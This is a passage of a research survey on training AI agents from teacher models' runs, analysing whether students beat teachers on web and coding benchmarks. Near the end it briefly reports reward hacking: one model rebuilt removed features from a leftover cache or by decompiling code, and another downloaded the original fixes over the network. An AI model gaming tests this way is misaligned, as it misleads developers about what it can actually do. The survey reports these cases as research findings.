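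Familiarity with the sites explains much of the student's advantage over GPT-4o mini. The student led on four of WebArena's five sites, by almost 10 points on the forum, but trailed on GitLab. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, the student completed 5.3% of tasks and GPT-4o mini completed 9.3%. The gap was less than one point on live sites similar to WebArena's, so the student trailed mainly on unfamiliar kinds of site.

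Gandhi and Neubig also trained the same starting model on data from NNetNav, an earlier project in which an agent explores a site and a model then labels its runs with tasks. That student scored 18.8% on WebArena, slightly below GPT-4o mini. They give no score for the model that produced NNetNav's runs, so the result provides little evidence about whether a student can beat its teacher.

*SynthAgent* (2025) trains two 7-billion-parameter models on synthetic data from five websites and tests them on the same two benchmarks, WebArena and the live sites of Online-Mind2Web. Its baselines are other methods of generating data, including Explorer's, so it compares training sets rather than a student with its teacher.

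### Learning from partly successful runs

Among the students for which both scores are available, the one in Logeswaran's project has the largest lead over its teacher. The student, which has 24 billion parameters, completed 29.9% of the tasks in BookingArena, a new benchmark of 120 travel-booking tasks on 20 live websites. Its teacher, Llama 3.1 405B, completed 22.5%.

The training data included much more than the teacher's successes. Logeswaran and colleagues split each task into conditions. "Find a hotel in Paris for the dates Aug 2 - 3, 2025" has three: the city, the arrival date and the departure date. If $n$ is the number of conditions, a run's score at any point is

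$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{conditions met}}{n}.$$

The team kept each run only up to the point where it first reached its highest score. If the agent stopped too early, a model rewrote the task to match what the agent had achieved. For example, when the agent was asked to book a hotel in New Orleans for three people but set only the city and date, the run became a successful search for hotels in New Orleans on that date.

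This expanded the usable data from about 16,000 complete successes to about 65,000 of the 150,000 runs. A student trained on complete successes alone scored 25.0%, solving only about three more tasks than the teacher, so most of the lead came from the extra data. Careful cutting may not have mattered much, though, because a student whose training included all the runs, even the failures, scored 29.4%.

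The 7.4-point lead amounts to about nine tasks. If the two models' outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks, the standard error of the gap is about four points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Live sites add noise because they can block one agent and not another.

It is also unclear whether the teacher could have scored higher in a different setup. With three worked examples in its prompt, it scored 22.5%, the same as the smaller Llama 3.3 70B in that setup. The tie may mean that the prompt or the sites limited the larger model's score. The paper gives no score for the student before training, so a better starting model could account for some of the student's lead. The student's prompt also differed from the teacher's, although both models read the page as text.

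The training tasks came from 1,000 popular websites, and the paper's examples include Booking.com and Hilton, both of which are also test sites. Familiarity may therefore have helped here as well, though not on every site, since the student completed half of its Booking.com tasks and none of its Hilton tasks.

### A much stronger teacher

With a strong recent teacher, the gap between student and teacher looks more like the one in coding. Lù and Reddy had Gemini 3 Pro explore six WebArena sites in the roles of 250 invented users and write 3,000 tasks. Each task included a hint about what success would look like, such as a new file with a certain name. Only the judge saw the hint, so the agent's runs contained no steps that depended on it. The judge accepted 2,322 runs.

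They trained Qwen3.5-9B on these runs and tested it on five benchmarks. The student trailed Gemini 3 Pro on all of them.

| Benchmark | Teacher (%) | Student before (%) | Student after (%) | Student's score as share of teacher's |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniWoB, single-page exercises | 74.7 | 63.2 | 69.0 | 92% |
| WebArena | 51.2 | 31.0 | 41.5 | 81% |
| VisualWebArena, tasks with images | 49.0 | 28.5 | 33.9 | 69% |
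| WorkArena L1, business software | 79.7 | 33.3 | 51.5 | 65% |
| WorkArena++ L2, longer business tasks | 41.6 | 2.2 | 9.7 | 23% |

The student came closest to its teacher on short exercises and fell furthest behind on long business tasks. This fits the theory that errors compound over longer runs, although the business tasks also use software the student had never seen. Its 18.2-point gain on WorkArena L1 shows that it learned skills that carry over to new sites.

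A smaller student in the same project, with 2 billion parameters, reached only 9.2% on WebArena after training on Gemini 3 Pro's runs. *InSTA*'s student is about the same size but completed 56.9% of its tasks, so those tasks must be far easier than WebArena's, or the judge far more lenient.

Teacher quality mattered more than the amount of data. Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model, produced 22,707 training steps compared with 16,353 from Gemini 3 Pro, partly because its failed runs tended to be longer. Students trained on Flash's runs fitted their training data more closely than those trained on Pro's, but did substantially worse on WebArena.

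### Rivals that weren't the teacher

Papers on web agents often compare a student with well-known models that had no part in its training. Lù and Reddy's student beat GPT-4o (31.5%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (36.0%) on WebArena. This shows that the student is a useful agent, but not that it surpassed its teacher.

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *WebWorld*. They trained a language model on over a million web interactions to predict the next page after each action, then let agents practise in this simulated web. Training on 8,000 of the simulated runs raised Qwen3-14B from 15.1% to 24.3% on WebArena, close to GPT-4o's 26.6%. Their description of the method gives no indication that GPT-4o produced the runs, so beating GPT-4o would not have shown that the model surpassed its teacher.

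A simulated web also adds a source of false successes. The simulator tends to show the outcome the agent was aiming for, such as a completed booking, even after a wrong click. A judge that sees only the simulated pages could not detect the error, and the student could learn actions that don't work on real sites.

These comparisons also depend heavily on the setup. GPT-4o scores 37.6% on WebArena in Gandhi and Neubig's tests, 31.5% in Lù and Reddy's and 26.6% in WebWorld's, so a student that scored 30% would beat GPT-4o only in WebWorld. The first two papers used the same software to run the browser, but one used all 812 tasks and the other used 381.

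The teacher is harder to identify for some agents. Microsoft's Fara-7B learned from runs by a multi-agent system, in which several models or copies of a model share the work. A fair test would have to run that whole system on the test tasks, because Fara-7B could beat any single member and still do worse than the full system. WebRL trains web agents with reinforcement learning, so the agents are best compared with their own earlier versions.

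### Where the wins occur

The table lists the comparisons in which the named teacher supplied at least some of the training trajectories. Each gap is the student's score minus the teacher's, in percentage points.

| Study | Teacher | Test | Teacher (%) | Student (%) | Gap | Familiar to the student? |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Trabucco and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 3,000 generated tasks | below 56.9 | 56.9 | above 0 | Same kind of task |
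| Logeswaran and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | BookingArena | 22.5 | 29.9 | +7.4 | Probably some sites |
| Gandhi and Neubig | GPT-4o mini | WebArena | 19.3 | 21.7 | +2.4 | Same sites |
| Pahuja and colleagues | GPT-4o | 100 generated tasks | 16.0 | 18.0 | +2.0 | Same kind of task |
| Gandhi and Neubig | GPT-4o mini | Online-Mind2Web | 9.3 | 5.3 | −4.0 | Mostly new sites |
| Pahuja and colleagues | GPT-4o | Mind2Web-Live | 25.3 | 19.3 | −6.0 | Tasks from elsewhere |
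| Lù and Reddy | Gemini 3 Pro | WebArena | 51.2 | 41.5 | −9.7 | Same sites |
| Gandhi and Neubig | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | WebArena | 45.4 | 21.7 | −23.7 | Same sites |
| Lù and Reddy | Gemini 3 Pro | WorkArena L1 | 79.7 | 51.5 | −28.2 | New software |

All four student wins came on kinds of task or site that the student had, or probably had, trained on. In the three with a known teacher score, the teacher completed less than a quarter of the tasks. Neither familiarity nor a weak teacher was enough alone. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed well ahead of students that had trained on the same sites used in the test, and GPT-4o mini beat its student on Online-Mind2Web despite completing less than a tenth of the tasks.

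Poor prompting is harder to assess because none of the four projects reports how much a better prompt would have improved the teacher. Poor prompting could plausibly explain why Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B lost to much smaller models. A developer could check by giving the teacher notes on the websites and a few of its own successful runs as examples, then testing it against the student.

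## Weaker teachers and task-by-task comparisons

A student can score lower than its teacher on average and still solve tasks that the teacher fails. Suppose a teacher solves 50 tasks out of 100, its student solves 40, and 30 of those are the same. The student has then solved ten tasks that the teacher failed, and the next round of training could use its successful runs on them. The teacher's average score may therefore be a poor guide to what the student can reach.

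Experiments from 2026 support part of this idea. A teacher's score only weakly predicts how good its students will be. The evidence that students solve new tasks is much weaker, because rerunning the old models would also solve new tasks.

### Bugs the student can't fix yet

The most direct test is *SWE-growth*, in which Liang and colleagues added a teacher to self-play. The student, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, resolves 27.7% of SWE-bench Pro, and the main teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, resolves 38.5%.

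They added the teacher because most of the generated bugs were useless for reinforcement learning. In a preliminary experiment, the student attempted each of 63 bugs four times. It never solved 47 of them, always solved three, and had mixed results on only 13. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 at least once.

Each round works as follows:

1. A second copy of the starting model, trained to create bugs, breaks a working codebase taken from one of 101 real issues. The bug must make the target tests fail and leave the other tests passing.
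2. The student attempts the bug four times. Unless it succeeds every time, the teacher makes four attempts too.
3. If the student always failed and the teacher succeeded at least twice, the student trains on actions from the teacher's successful runs.
4. The student tries again. Reinforcement learning then uses the tasks that the student solves some of the time, but less often than the teacher.
5. The bug creator earns a reward if either kind of training could use its bug.

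In the reinforcement-learning step, the teacher only helps choose tasks, and the student learns from its own runs. Before the first round, the student also trained briefly on successful runs by Kimi K3, which brought it to 28.5%.

| Training | SWE-bench Pro (%) | TerminalBench 2.1 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (starting model) | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| Self-play without a teacher | 29.1 | 13.1 |
| Self-play with teacher demonstrations | 29.9 | 14.7 |
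| Imitation of teacher runs from over 6,500 tasks | 30.8 | 9.8 |
| SWE-growth, two rounds | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| Teacher | 38.5 | 42.1 |

Each score is the average of three evaluations. SWE-growth's 4-point gain on SWE-bench Pro is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real. Its lead over ordinary imitation is only 0.9 points, about one standard error. The method looks better on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks not used in training. Imitation made the student slightly worse on those tasks.

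More rounds didn't bring the student up to its teacher's score. Liang and colleagues continued until scores on a separate set of tasks stopped improving, and the student reached 32.0% on SWE-bench Pro. Starting from 400 or 1,000 issues instead of 101 raised this to 32.6% and 33.3%, still at least five points below the teacher.

Imitation accounts for little of the gain. In the first round, which began at 28.5%, imitation alone gave 29.1%, reinforcement learning alone gave 28.5% and the two together gave 30.2%. In the second round, which began at 30.2%, imitation alone added 0.2 points, reaching 30.4%, and reinforcement learning alone added 1.2 points. The 30.4% also includes the effect of the first round's reinforcement learning, so 29.1% is the better figure for a student that only imitates.

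The model received very little training. The imitation stage of the first round used 36 single actions, 20 of them from the teacher, and updated the model five times. Reinforcement learning added nine more updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $5 \times 10^{-8}$, 1/200 of the rate in the Terminal-Lego study described below. It is surprising that so little training changed the score at all. Testing whether the teacher limits the student would require a student that had learned far more from the teacher.

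### How many of the new tasks are really new

Liang and colleagues also compared the models task by task after one round, this time without the Kimi K3 runs. Of 688 tasks that all three models completed, the trained student solved 20 that neither its starting model nor the teacher had solved. They take this as evidence that the student went beyond its teacher's coverage.

The comparison does not include a second run of the starting model as a control. Agents' results vary so much between runs that a second run alone would solve some new tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE, the model from Together AI and Agentica, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. In five runs it solved 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. Four more runs of an unchanged model therefore added about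 92 of the 500 tasks to those solved in an average single run.

These figures also show how often two runs of the same model disagree. DeepSWE solved 37.4% of tasks in some but not all of five runs ($52.9 - 15.5$). Two of those runs picked at random disagree 40% of the time on a task with one or four successes, and 60% of the time on a task with two or three. Two runs of DeepSWE should therefore disagree on 15 to 22% of all tasks. The same calculation gives 11 to 16% for Devstral-2, a stronger and steadier model from Mistral.

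In SWE-growth, the student's results before and after training differed on 15% of the 721 tasks that both versions completed. The trained student solved 65 tasks that the earlier version had failed, and failed 44 that the earlier version had solved. Rerunning the same model might change as many results, so only the excess of gains over losses is evidence of improvement.

A paired test asks how often an imbalance this large would arise by luck. If training had done nothing, each of the 109 changed tasks would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and

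$$z = \frac{65 - 44}{\sqrt{65 + 44}} = \frac{21}{10.4} \approx 2.0.$$

The exact version of the test gives $p \approx 0.055$, which is borderline. The net gain is 2.9 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4. Averaged over three evaluations, the same setup gained only 1.7 points, so chance probably inflated the gain in this comparison a little.

The losses allow a rough estimate of how many of the 20 tasks a rerun of the starting model would have gained. Scaled down to 688 tasks, the student gained about 62 and lost about 42. The teacher had failed 20 of the tasks gained, or roughly a third. If a rerun had gained 42 tasks and the teacher had failed the same share of them, 13 or 14 would have counted as new. That leaves six or seven tasks that might reflect training, too few to distinguish from noise.

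Some results on individual tasks look more solid. One task in Qutebrowser, a web browser, requires the agent to turn an overflow into a particular error. The trained student succeeded in all three attempts, the teacher in two and the starting model in none. On a task in Open Library, an online book catalogue, the student failed all three attempts, while the teacher and the starting model each succeeded in two. In one of its failed attempts, the student wrote the function the task needed but never called it. Liang and colleagues chose both examples as illustrations, so neither shows how common such changes are.

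Running all three models repeatedly would settle the question. It would be convincing if the student solved a task in most of ten runs and the other two models never solved it in ten runs each. Liang and colleagues evaluated the starting model three times, so they could have done at least a crude version of this check.

### A teacher no better than its student

Using a teacher that is no better than the student is the easiest way to test whether a teacher's average matters. Liang and colleagues repeated one round with Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher. It solved 192 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks, while the starting model solved 199. On the 688 tasks that all the models completed, the trained student solved 208, the starting model 195 and the teacher 192. The student also solved 25 tasks that both of the others failed.

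The student beat its teacher by 16 tasks, or 2.3 percentage points. Liang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the two disagreed on, but if they disagreed on a fifth of the tasks (138), the standard error of the lead is $\sqrt{138} \approx 12$ tasks. The lead would reach two standard errors only if they disagreed on at most 64 tasks (9%). Two runs of the same model disagree more often than that in Bjarnason's data, so the result is suggestive at best. The student's gain over its own starting model is smaller, at 13 tasks.

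The teacher may also have been weak only in this scaffold. In *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the same teacher, Qwen3.5-9B, resolves 35.9% of SWE-bench Pro, averaged over four runs, compared with 26.3% here. The trained student resolves 208 tasks, or 30.2%, so a developer would probably prefer the teacher in the other scaffold.

A teacher with a similar average could still plausibly help, because it needs to succeed only where the student fails. But when each model gets four attempts, luck can look like a difference in skill. If both models had a 30% chance of solving a bug, the student would fail all four attempts while the teacher succeeded at least twice about 8% of the time. The teacher's successful runs would still be correct demonstrations, but of how to solve a bug the student could already solve sometimes.

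Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim for weak teachers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, which uses interactive tasks that are simpler to score than whole codebases. They train a small model on expert demonstrations, then have it attempt each task many times. They merge runs that share their early actions into a tree and look for points where one continuation scored better than another. They then train a larger model to prefer the better continuation. They report that this larger model can outperform a copy trained on the expert demonstrations.

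This fits the earlier weak-to-strong results, in which a capable student ignored some of its teacher's errors. However, the environment scores every run, so the larger model doesn't rely on the small model's judgment. The small model mostly supplies varied attempts, and its failures are useful too because they show which branch is wrong.

### Better agents with worse students

A stronger teacher did not help SWE-growth's student more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro, 12.7 points above the usual teacher, but the student it guided reached 31.1%, compared with 31.7% under the usual teacher. The choice of teacher could hardly have mattered with so little training.

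In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained student models on thousands of runs and found large differences. Their system, Terminal-Lego, turns questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into command-line tasks. A language model writes the instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and the system keeps a task only if the solution passes the tests in a fresh container.

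Four teachers attempted the tasks in the same scaffold, Terminus-2, which gives the model a single terminal. To keep task difficulty equal, the team used only tasks that all four had solved, with 8,100 successful runs from each teacher. It then trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's runs separately and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, also in Terminus-2.

| Teacher | Teacher's score (%) | Turns per training run | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
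|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Claude was the best agent but produced the worst students, while DeepSeek was the worst agent and produced the best students. Each score is based on 267 attempts, three at each of the benchmark's 89 tasks. DeepSeek's larger student had only three more successes than GLM-5's, which means little. Claude's students trailed DeepSeek's by 14 successes at the larger size and 13 at the smaller, so the evidence that Claude taught badly is stronger than the evidence that DeepSeek taught best.

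None of the students surpassed its teacher. The larger student reached 24.3% after further training on 15,300 DeepSeek runs, including 2,500 failed ones, which left it 15 points behind DeepSeek. Claude's larger student was 54 points behind Claude. The gap was smaller with the weaker teacher, DeepSeek, mainly because DeepSeek scored lower.

### Looking before acting

Yang, Tao and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a teacher checks its environment. DeepSeek tends to list a folder or read a file before changing anything, and then inspects the result. They found that 13.4% of DeepSeek's actions followed a look at the relevant file or folder, compared with 2.5% of Claude's.

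Claude's short runs may therefore have the same fault as runs made with a hint, because a strong model can often guess what a file contains and edit it straight away.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the team told Claude to inspect the environment thoroughly before writing anything, then collected new runs on the same tasks. The share of supported actions rose to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose from 15.4% to 19.5%, level with GLM-5's student. Claude also solved 95.4% of about 15,000 Terminal-Lego tasks, up from 88.7%. Its ability hadn't changed, so much of its weakness as a teacher must have come from its working habits.

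The team found less support for two other explanations, that longer runs contain more to learn from and that students benefit from practice at recovering from errors. When the team compared DeepSeek's longest and shortest successful runs on the same tasks, the longest produced slightly worse students. DeepSeek also still produced the best students when the team used only runs without error messages.

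The team also stopped training the student on turns that only looked at something, but kept those turns as context. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. This test is confounded because it also removed 40% of the turns the student trained on. When the team removed equal numbers of turns, dropping relevant looks gave 17.2% and dropping other looks gave 19.7%. The direction fits the explanation, but the difference is only about seven successes.

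The main comparison has a related problem. It matched the number of runs but not turns, so DeepSeek's students had nearly twice as many turns to learn from as Claude's. The result for DeepSeek's longest runs suggests that the extra turns don't fully explain the difference between the students, though training on equal numbers of turns would have been a better check.

Failed runs also helped the larger student. It scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek runs, about the same as after 8,100 successful Claude runs. The smaller student gained almost nothing from the failed runs.

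### Format and fit

Other projects have also found that how well a model solves tasks doesn't reliably predict how well it teaches. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest candidate teacher but produced the weakest students, which scored about 5 points below GLM-4.7's on Terminal-Bench 2.0. SERA's two teachers had similar scores, but their students performed very differently. In *From Patches to Trajectories*, the teacher that solved more of the training tasks produced slightly worse students.

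Sometimes a teacher's runs harm a student because of their format rather than their content. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) found that training on successful runs by OpenAI's o3-mini made a student worse, while training on runs by Claude and Qwen3-235B on the same tasks helped. o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and called the tool in the next, and the student learned to write turns that contained only reasoning and stopped calling tools. Joining each reasoning turn with the tool call that followed it fixed the problem.

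The best teacher also depends on the student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired many teachers and students on reasoning problems, without tools. Models with 235 and 671 billion parameters were often worse teachers than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, and very strong teachers often failed to help very small students. Neither size nor model family was a reliable guide to choosing a pair.

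One way around a poor fit is to let the student produce the runs. He, Chen and colleagues compared this with imitating the teacher's runs, using Qwen3.5-9B as the student, the larger Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher, and 5,000 training tasks. Imitation, with failed runs included, lowered the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 35.9% to 34.5%. Having the teacher score every token of the student's own runs, as in Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation but without extra feedback, brought the student to 37.9%. A variant that compared the two models on 128 candidate tokens at each position reached 39.4%.

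He, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the failed runs would probably have helped plain imitation. They give no score for the teacher, so the experiment can't show whether the student overtook it. It does suggest that a good agent whose runs are hard to copy can still judge the student's own work well. The training formula matters, though. With GLM-4.5-Air as the student, the 128-candidate variant led to endless repetition, even as the measured gap between student and teacher kept shrinking.

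## What developers report about released models

Most of the students discussed so far were small models trained on modest budgets. Developers of large released models also train on agent runs, often produced by an earlier model or by specialised versions of the new one. When the new model outscores its teacher, the developer has usually also changed the base model, the data, the reinforcement learning and the scaffold, so it is hard to tell how much the runs contributed to the higher score.

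The clearest evidence comes from developers who train several specialists from one model and then merge them. In two such projects, the merged model scored within a point of its coding specialist on SWE-bench Verified.

### New models trained on older models' runs

Alibaba's Qwen team used its previous coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, to train a much smaller successor. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the new model has 80 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The teacher attempted synthetic coding tasks in six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code. The team then used fixed rules to remove runs that failed the task, contained malformed tool calls or never signalled that they had finished.

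The team used the remaining runs in mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning, along with much more ordinary code and text. It then fine-tuned the model, trained four specialists from it and distilled them back into one model. The software engineering specialist also went through reinforcement learning, during which its average run grew from 50 to 130 turns.

The finished model resolved 71.3% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands. The Qwen team left the teacher out of its agent comparisons, but Ludwig and colleagues report that it resolved 69.6% in the same scaffold. The difference is eight or nine issues, and the evaluations may have used different limits, so the two models are roughly level. SWE-Hero-32B, which was trained only to imitate the same teacher's runs, scored seven points below the teacher. Reinforcement learning may account for much of the difference between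 the two students, though they also started from different base models.

The report does compare teacher and student on coding tests without an agent. The student scored 58.9% on LiveCodeBench and its teacher 44.9%, while the teacher led by two points on full-stack development. Training on agent runs can't explain the student's whole lead on LiveCodeBench, because Qwen3-Next, a general model from the same family, already scored 51.8%.

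Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 is closer to a model that learns from itself. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on its successor, says that GLM-4.5's agent training used iterative self-distillation and outcome supervision. *GLM-4.5* (2025) reports that the model resolved 64.2% of SWE-bench Verified. That score reflects all of the model's training, so it can't show whether the model from any one round surpassed the model from the round before. For GLM-5, the team developed a reinforcement learning method that

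learns continuously from long runs.

### Merging specialists

Training a model on one kind of task can make it worse at others. Many developers therefore train a specialist model for each kind, then use the specialists to teach one general model. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers used multi-teacher on-policy distillation to do this.

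As in *SWE-OPD*, a teacher scores every token of the student's own runs, here the specialist for that kind of task. In a common version, each token $y_t$ gets the weight

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the task and $y_{<t}$ is the run so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 30% and the specialist 60%, the weight is $+0.69$, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 20% and the specialist 1%, the weight is $-3.0$. Once the two models agree, every weight is zero, so this method has no built-in reason to take the student past the specialist. Like DAgger, though, it corrects the student's own mistakes.

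In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared this method with several alternatives. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used reinforcement learning to train copies of it as specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Every method in the table starts from either the fine-tuned model or these specialists.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Share of the specialist's gain |
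|---|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 35.8 | 0% |
| Coding specialist | 51.2 | 100% |
| Imitation of the specialists' recorded runs | 45.8 | 65% |
| On-policy distillation | 50.4 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains together | 48.8 | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 47.8 | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 39.6 | 25% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 48.8 | 84% |

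The student that imitated recorded runs scored 5.4 points lower than the specialist. Each model attempted each task only once, but the gap is probably real, because its standard error is about two points if the models' outcomes differ on a fifth of the tasks. The student and specialist have the same architecture and come from the same model, so a difference in size can't explain the gap.

Errors that compound over a long run are a more likely cause. On instruction following, where a single answer completes the task, the imitation student slightly outscored the specialist overall. However, the student had to learn all three domains at once, which may have lowered its coding performance. The paper also doesn't say whether the team removed failed runs.

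With on-policy distillation, the student solved four fewer issues than the specialist, effectively a tie. It approached the specialist's level after about 30,000 coding runs, whereas joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 samples in each domain. The overall saving is smaller because the coding specialist had already trained on about 150,000 runs.

### A second round

Ma and colleagues used a merged model as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the first merged model scored 77.9%. Further reinforcement learning raised the new specialist's score to 81.5%, and the second merged model scored 79.8%.

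The team scaled scores across all three domains so that 0 is the starting model and 1 is the first set of specialists. The first merged model scored 0.94, the second set of specialists 1.03, and the second merged model 0.99. The second merged model therefore only roughly matched the first specialists. The team trained no new coding specialist in this round, so the result doesn't show whether a coding agent would keep improving.

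The student got worse when the team replaced its mathematics specialist teacher with Qwen3-235B, a stronger and much larger outside model. It scored 51.6% on a 2026 mathematics contest, compared with 54.5% before distillation and 65.3% when taught by the specialist. A version of the method that used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position scored 0.4%. At the start, the outside teacher's predictions differed from the student's almost five times as much as the specialist's did. This fits the earlier finding that the best agent isn't always the best teacher.

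### Merged models at full scale

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists scores on four agent benchmarks for Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter student model before and after merging, and for the best teacher. The model's first fine-tuning data came from Xiaomi's own specialised models, and its coding training used reinforcement learning in about 120,000 environments.

| Benchmark | Before (%) | Best teacher (%) | After (%) | Gap to teacher |
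|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | −0.8 |
| Tau2-Bench, tool use in customer service | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | +0.7 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom tasks only | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | +0.3 |
| BrowseComp, hard web searches | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | −6.3 |

The gaps on coding and customer service are small enough to be noise. On BrowseComp, the student gained less than a third of the teacher's advantage. The BrowseComp teacher was trained with supervised fine-tuning, whereas the other three teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, so it may have behaved less like the student. The report includes no test of this explanation.

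Xiaomi's usual procedure also isn't pure distillation. It adds a reward for the final outcome to each token's weight:

$$A_t^{\text{total}} = A_t + \alpha A^{\text{outcome}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of the outcome. Unlike the specialist's probabilities, this term can reward the student for solving a task that the specialist fails. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), which describes the same design in the later MiMo-V2.5, says that it frees the student from any single teacher's ceiling. If MiMo-V2-Flash's small leads are real, the outcome reward could be responsible for them.

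Distillation can also be adjusted to push the student beyond the specialists. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes ExOPD, a method that amplifies the teacher's training signal so that the student does more than match the teacher. Of the methods compared, only ExOPD produced a merged student that consistently outperformed every specialist. The tests covered mathematics and code generation, not long sequences of tool calls in which errors can compound.

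DeepSeek relies on merging even more heavily. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation from more than ten specialists entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous model. DeepSeek first trained each specialist in its own domain with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. During distillation, it compares the models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, because it found that comparing only the sampled token's probability often made training unstable. Ma's team did not see this instability when the specialists started from the same model as the student.

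Moonshot AI seems to have used a similar method for Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model. Study notes titled *Kimi K3*, by Diogenes / Oratis, describe nine specialist models, each for one domain and one level of reasoning effort, which Moonshot merged by on-policy distillation. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) compares the finished model with rivals such as Claude Fable 5, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model matched its own specialists.

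In all these projects, distillation mainly preserves what the specialists learned. In Ma's experiment, reinforcement learning produced the 15-point coding gain, and the best merging method kept nearly all of it.

### Hints in Composer 2.5

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, used a model as its own teacher in training Composer 2.5. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the problem as credit assignment. A run can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one bad call barely changes the final reward, and the model gets little indication of which call was wrong.

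If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on, Cursor inserts a short reminder listing the available tools just before the bad call. The reminder lowers the probability the model gives to the wrong tool and raises the probability of a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the reminder towards those with it, as in Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation, but only for that turn. Ordinary reinforcement learning continues over the whole run. Cursor also applied the method to other behaviour, such as coding style and communication.

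Cursor reports that Composer 2.5 improves substantially on Composer 2 but does not report the effect of the hints separately. Both models started from the same open checkpoint, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so a new base model can't explain the improvement. But Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks, and Cursor selected and created harder tasks as the model improved. An outside summary, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, notes that some of the pretraining and fine-tuning data is undisclosed.

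The new tasks had their own weakness, because the model could pass the tests without showing the skill that the task was meant to teach. In many of them, Cursor removed a feature from a codebase and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model worked out the deleted function's signature from a leftover cache. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

### Separating the runs from everything else

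A successor model can be better than its predecessor before any agent training begins because it has a new base model. Kimi K3's developers say changes to its architecture, training and data made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. Even if K3 had trained on K2's runs, a higher score than K2's would not show that those runs caused the improvement.

MiMo-V2-Flash's score on BrowseComp rises from 45.4% to 58.3% when the scaffold manages context differently, a gain twice the gap between the student and its teacher. The Qwen team found that training on runs from one scaffold helped much less in others, so a successor trained in a new scaffold may beat its predecessor in that scaffold but not in others.

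Reinforcement learning can also produce false gains. Qwen's coding specialist learned to retrieve the original fixes over the network, even after the team had deleted later commits from the codebase. The team then blocked commands that combined a repository link with a download tool.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an experiment that applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model using only synthetic agent tasks. The fine-tuned model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks. The model that created the tasks had solved only 12% of a sample of 50, so a model can write useful training tasks that are mostly too hard for it to solve.

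*K2-Horizon* (2026) follows a 375-billion-parameter model through training in a fixed scaffold. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 37.8% after mid-training to 70.2% at release, although reinforcement learning included no tasks related to that benchmark. During reinforcement learning, the share of runs with loops fell only from 12.9% to 11.6%, but exact repetitions within the loops fell from 61.8% of consecutive turns to 0.3%. After a final round of fine-tuning, nearly all the remaining repeated commands were commands to wait. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning seem to have fixed different faults, so neither can be credited with the whole gain.

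A developer could measure what an older model's runs add by starting with four copies of one base model and giving them the same general training. Two would also train on the older model's successful runs, and the other two on an equal amount of other data. One model from each pair would then get the same amount of reinforcement learning. The developer would evaluate all four models and the older model several times each, using the same scaffold and limits.

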